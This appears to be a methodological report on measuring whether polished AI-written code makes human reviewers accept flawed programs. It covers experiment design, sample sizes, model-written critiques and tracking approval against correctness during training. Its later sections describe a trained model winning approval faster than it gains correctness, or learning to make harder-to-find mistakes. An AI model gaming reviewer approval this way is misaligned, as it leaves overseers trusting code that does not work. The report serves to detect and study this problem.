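Each reviewer should see only one version of any program. With 20 programs in four versions each, a reviewer can see five programs in each version, and rotating the assignments can give every version of every program the same number of reviews. The order should also be random, since Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* that students answered questions about code faster as a session went on, without becoming less accurate.

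Reviewers should not know who or what wrote the code, because knowing can change their judgment. In Iannone's experiment, 93 participants chose between two AI-written patches for each of four vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them reconsider. Participants switched 17% of the time when told that their choice was AI-made, and 6% when told it was human-made. The 14 professionals switched equally often either way, but they made only four switches, so their results don't rule out a bias as large as the students'. Reviewers may still guess the author from the style, so it is worth asking for their guesses at the end.

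The instructions should neither warn reviewers of bugs nor assure them that the code is sound. Iannone and colleagues told participants that every patch had passed its tests. Professionals then mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for students, perhaps because the professionals assumed the patches worked. It is more neutral to ask reviewers whether they would merge the change, and then why. The reasons matter because a reviewer may reject a flawed program for its ugly names without noticing the flaw, and that rejection would still count as correct in the false-acceptance rate.

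Reviewers should get the same time limit and pay for every version of the code. Paying per review would reward skimming, but a large bonus for accuracy could hide the effect being tested by removing the temptation to skim that polish is supposed to create. A flat rate is closer to how companies pay reviewers.

Attention checks can also spoil the evaluation. In Iannone's experiment, the researchers excluded the 26 people who failed most of the simple questions about the patches. That was sensible for their purposes, but if polish makes people skim, excluding those who skimmed would hide the effect. It is safer to ask such questions about a practice program that everyone sees in the same form.

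### Separating the ingredients of polish

If polished code gets more approval, developers will want to know which part of the polish is responsible. Researchers can vary formatting, comments and structure independently, which gives eight appearances for each correct program and eight for each flawed one. Each review contributes to the estimate of all three effects, so they do not need eight times as many reviews. But each feature probably has a smaller effect than all three together, and small effects take large samples to detect.

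True and false comments need a separate comparison. Flawed programs could have no comment, a true but harmless comment, or a false assurance of similar length and tone. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of having a comment, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the false claim. For the database function, the false assurance could be the comment about validation. The correct version of the function should carry the same comment, to show whether reviewers became more lenient in general or less able to spot flaws.

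Asking reviewers what influenced them would be easier but less reliable. At the end of Iannone's experiment, 82% of participants agreed that added comments had influenced their decisions, but only 8% of their written explanations for individual choices cited more or better comments. These figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the first covers the whole session, but they give very different impressions of how much comments mattered.

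### Analysing the verdicts

The main result is the false-acceptance rate for polished code minus the rate for plain code. With the acceptance rates for correct programs, evaluators can also measure separately how well people distinguish correct code from incorrect code (d′) and how lenient they are (c).

A logistic model can use all the verdicts together while allowing for strict reviewers and difficult programs:

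log-odds of acceptance = a + b₁ × correct + b₂ × polished + b₃ × correct × polished + reviewer effect + program effect

"Correct" and "polished" are 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise, so b₂ is the effect of polish on flawed code and b₂ + b₃ is its effect on correct code. In the earlier invented case where polish made reviewers more lenient, they accepted 42% of flawed programs instead of 30%, and 80% of correct ones instead of 70%. If we ignore the reviewer and program effects, b₂ is 0.52 and b₃ is only 0.01. In the case where polish hid flaws, b₂ is 0.44 and b₃ is −0.88. A clearly negative b₃ is a sign that reviewers have become worse at telling correct code from flawed code.

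The choice of program can have a very large effect. Tufano and colleagues used a similar model to predict whether a developer would find a seeded problem. After adjusting for the type of problem and the developer's experience, they found that the odds of finding it were 87% lower in a set of text-handling functions than in a maze generator. If the polished versions had come from the harder program, polish would have appeared to make problems much harder to find.

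### How many reviews it takes

Suppose reviewers accept 30% of plain flawed programs (p₁) and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 40% (p₂). They choose the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real rise of that size four times out of five. If every judgement is independent, the number of judgements of flawed code in each arm (plain or polished) is

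n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, 0.35. The answer is about 355.

Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are stricter than others. If half the reviewers see only polished code and half see only plain code, a few lenient people in one half can create a difference that looks like an effect of polish. The sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flawed programs each person judges and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements. With ten programs per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 675 judgements.

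If each reviewer sees both kinds, personal strictness affects both arms and mostly cancels out. The factor is then 1 − ρ, or 0.9. The table assumes that each reviewer judges ten flawed programs.

| Rise to detect | Who sees polished code | Judgements per arm | Reviewers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | Half the reviewers | 675 | 135 |
| 30% to 40% | All reviewers, half the time | 320 | 64 |
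| 30% to 35% | Half the reviewers | 2,615 | 523 |
| 30% to 35% | All reviewers, half the time | 1,240 | 248 |

Showing each reviewer both plain and polished code is much cheaper than showing each reviewer only one kind. But reviewers who see very plain and very polished code side by side may guess the purpose of the experiment and correct for it, or may judge each program by contrast with the last.

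Each reviewer also has to review correct programs. With ten flawed and ten correct programs, at ten minutes each, a session lasts over three hours, and the smallest experiment in the table takes more than 200 hours of reviewing. An even split also makes flaws much more common than they are on many projects, which could make reviewers more suspicious than usual. If only one program in five had a flaw, each person would have to review 50 programs to judge ten flawed ones.

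These figures hold only if polish has the same effect on every program. If it instead raises false acceptance by ten points on average, with a standard deviation of ten points between programs, the power with 20 programs falls from 80% to about 66%. Spreading the same number of reviews over 60 programs raises it to about 75%. Adding programs can therefore be a better use of money than adding reviewers, and many reviewers judging only four programs would tell us little about code in general.

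A change in d′ is harder to detect than a change in false acceptance. With 355 independent judgements of each of the four versions, the experiment has 80% power to detect a change in d′ of about 0.4. That is enough to detect the drop in the invented case where polish hid flaws and d′ fell by half, but a smaller loss of ability to tell correct code from flawed code could be mistaken for leniency.

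### Cheaper controls

A company that compares models every week cannot run this experiment each time. It can reduce the influence of appearance in other ways, though each has its own weakness.

The easiest way to reduce the effect of polish is to run the same formatter on all code before anyone sees it. Arvan and colleagues did this with Google's formatter for Java so that layout would not affect their results. A formatter fixes indentation, spacing and line breaks while removing little that a reviewer needs. It doesn't change names, comments or the division into functions, so a bare database function with variables called `q` and `u` would come out better spaced but with the same names. Recent models' code may need little reformatting anyway.

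Stripping comments goes further and does more damage. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, examined 604,000 functions and methods from 49 large projects in five programming languages. Comments tended to appear in code that was longer, more complex and harder to read, presumably because programmers comment on code that needs explaining. Removing comments therefore takes away help where reviewers need it most. It also prevents reviewers from crediting a model for disclosing a limitation or marking it down for false comments.

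It is also unclear how much understanding reviewers would lose without comments. Chin and Holmes note that comments improved perceived readability but not understanding in Börstler and Paech's experiment, while a replication found the reverse. As a compromise, an evaluation can ask reviewers for a verdict without comments, then show them the comments and ask again. If many reviewers switch from rejecting a flawed program to accepting it, the comments are misleading them. This probably underestimates the effect, because some reviewers will keep their first answer to be consistent.

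Reviewers who can run the code will catch only the errors that appear on the inputs they try. The students in Wen's experiment could run the code and still accepted nearly half of the trained model's incorrect programs.

Scoring correctness and style separately gives people somewhere to record that they like the layout. McAleese and colleagues similarly had raters score written critiques of code on whether each critique caught a known bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained invented or trivial ones, and how helpful it was overall. Raters agreed with each other more when they had a description of the known bug. Without such a reference, a good impression of the style can easily raise the correctness score, even when the two are scored separately.

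Polish has a harder time influencing answers that can be checked. Arvan and colleagues compared several measures of how hard code is to understand with a ranking by five experienced engineers. The time students took to work out a program's output correlated at 0.86 with the engineers' ranking. Students' own ratings of difficulty correlated less strongly, at 0.50 for the program and 0.64 for the task. The gap between these correlations is uncertain because the study used only eight programs. Still, an evaluator could replace "How correct is this code, from 1 to 7?" with "What does it return for this input?" or "Give an input that makes it fail", and mark the answers.

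The last option is to collect ordinary votes and adjust for style afterwards. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, tested this by telling a Llama model to change its style and having GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. Asking for more detail raised the model's score from 44.5 to 53.5. After the adjustment, the detailed answers scored 39.8, slightly below the normal answers at 41.7, so the advantage from added detail was gone.

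Asking for more formatting barely changed the raw score (44.9), but the adjustment lowered it to 34.9, well below 41.7. The extra formatting may have made the answers worse, with the judge's preference for formatting hiding the decline in the raw score. Or the adjustment may have subtracted a benefit that these answers never received. The scores fit either explanation, and adjusting code ratings for the number of comments would raise the same doubt.

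### Critiques written by a model

Developers can also try to make reviewers better at finding faults, so that appearance matters less. The best-known attempt is CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained to point out problems in code. CriticGPT caught far more of the deliberately inserted bugs than their contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes over each review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than those working alone, but also reported more invented and trivial problems. They reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

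Much of this evidence is people's ratings of critiques. In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, for example, a second trainer preferred the assisted critique to the unassisted one more than 60% of the time. Raters might prefer a longer and more fluent critique for the same reasons they might prefer polished code. The catch rate for seeded bugs is stronger evidence, but nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to accept a program, so the experiments don't measure a false-acceptance rate.

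McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers, most of them not code, that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, another person looked at the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic flagged one answer in four, the problems confirmed this way would also affect 6% of all the "flawless" answers.

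The main evidence against a benefit comes from Tufano and colleagues. The developers in their study found a median of 50% of the seeded problems in a program, whether they worked alone or started from a review by GPT-4. The AI reviews already contained 42% of the problems on average, so developers who had them added few of their own. The estimated effect of having a review has a wide margin of error, from halving the odds of finding a problem to doubling them. But developers who had a review concentrated on the places it mentioned, which may explain why they did no better. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after people have submitted their own comments.

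The two results can be reconciled by looking at how much reviewers found on their own. OpenAI's contractors made few comments when they worked alone, so a list of possible problems could add a lot. Tufano's developers already found half the problems unaided, and GPT-4 found no more than that. Both studies used models that are now old. A critic that catches nearly every bug would help, since Tufano's developers kept nearly all the points in a review that listed every planted problem.

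*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared reviews of 179 pull requests by people and by ChatGPT. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' comments. About 40% of the extra issues it raised were meaningful, so its reviews can add something, but someone has to discard the rest.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) measures whether a program is more correct after an AI review than before, which is a better standard than how plausible the comments sound. It counts the programs the review fixed separately from those it broke. For human reviewers, the equivalent is to count the flawed programs they reject only when they have the critique, and the correct programs they wrongly reject because of it.

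To test whether critiques reduce the effect of polish in particular, researchers could add them to randomly chosen reviews in the four-version experiment. Even if critiques eliminated a ten-point effect of polish, detecting that change would take about four times as many reviews as detecting the effect itself. The critic also reads the code, so the docstrings that sway a reviewer might bias the critic too.

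### Watching the gap during training

When developers train a model on approval, they can check whether approval is rising faster than correctness. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), they have the model solve the same set of tasks, all kept out of training. Reviewers judge the programs without knowing which checkpoint wrote them, and the developers check correctness with thorough tests that play no part in the reward. If the share of programs approved minus the share correct grows between checkpoints, approval is rising faster than correctness.

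The figures in this table are invented.

| Checkpoint | Correct | Approved | Gap (points) | Share of correct code accepted | Share of flawed code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 55% | 5 | 80% | 30% |
| First | 60% | 60% | 0 | 80% | 30% |
| Second | 60% | 67% | 7 | 85% | 40% |
| Third | 60% | 76% | 16 | 90% | 55% |

Training works as intended up to the first checkpoint, and the programs improve. After that, approval rises by 16 points while correctness stays the same, so someone who looked only at approval would think the model was improving fastest during this later stage.

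The last two columns are necessary because the gap mixes two kinds of error. If q is the share of programs that are correct, h is the share of correct programs that reviewers accept and f is the false-acceptance rate, then

gap = (1 − q) × f − q × (1 − h)

At the first checkpoint the gap is zero only because reviewers wrongly accept 12 of every 100 programs and wrongly reject another 12, so the errors cancel out. The gap also fell from five points to zero because fewer programs were flawed, with no change in how reviewers judge. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that reviewers judge well, and the warning sign is a rising false-acceptance rate.

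Small samples will miss early growth in the gap. With 200 programs per checkpoint and one review of each, the margin of error on a change in the gap is about ten points, so the increase at the second checkpoint could be chance. Reviewers may also become stricter or more tired over the months of a training run. Mixing some programs from the starting model into every batch would reveal this.

The gap can grow for reasons other than polish. In Wen's experiment, approval rose but correctness did not, even though the faulty code became harder to read. Developers can identify the cause by rewriting flawed programs from the third checkpoint in the plainer style of the starting model, without changing their behaviour, and giving them to new reviewers. If the false-acceptance rate drops back towards 30%, the style caused the increase. If it stays near 55%, the model has learned to make mistakes that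 are harder to find, and better tests or critiques would help more than a penalty for excessive comments.

### Short programs and student reviewers

Experiments on code comprehension have to simplify the work they study. In *Evidence for the Design of Code Comprehension Experiments*, Wyrich (2023) notes that two surveys of such experiments list over 50 categories of threat to validity, but hardly any papers cite evidence on how much a threat matters. For the most commonly discussed threats, he found evidence both for and against an effect. For instance, programming experience changes the results of some experiments but not others. Pointing out that the participants were students is therefore a weak criticism without a reason why students would respond differently to what is being tested.

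Polish may affect students and professionals differently. Professionals have seen more neat code fail, which could make them sceptical, but they have also had longer to learn that neat human code usually works. Arvan's results give limited support for using students. With a suitable measure, students' performance ranked programs by difficulty in much the same order as experts did. Students are therefore useful for trying out the materials and identifying seeded faults to drop because everybody or nobody finds them. The results do not show that students would accept the same share of flawed code as professionals, or that polish would sway them equally.

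Short programs may be a more serious limitation. Arvan's methods were 18 to 22 lines long and needed no knowledge of the rest of a project, and many of the experiments that Chin and Holmes list used a few dozen lines at most. One well-known model of readability was based on snippets of 4 to 11 lines, and a later analysis of the same data found that it did not generalise well to longer code. A reviewer with ten minutes can read every line of a 20-line function but has to decide what to skip in a 600-line pull request, and polish can influence that decision. Good structure also helps more in a long change, because it shows where to look. An experiment on short functions could therefore underestimate both how much polish misleads reviewers and how much good structure helps them.

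A company could get closer to real conditions by running the experiment on its own pull requests. When its coding agent submits a change, a program would choose at random whether reviewers see a plain or a polished version, and they would review it as usual. The company wouldn't need to seed faults, because the agent will make mistakes anyway, and it could identify them after the review with extensive tests and an expert audit of a random sample. Reviewers would need to have agreed to take part in such experiments. The company would also have to audit changes before they reach customers, and if flawed changes were rare, it might need thousands of pull requests to collect the 320 judgements per arm.
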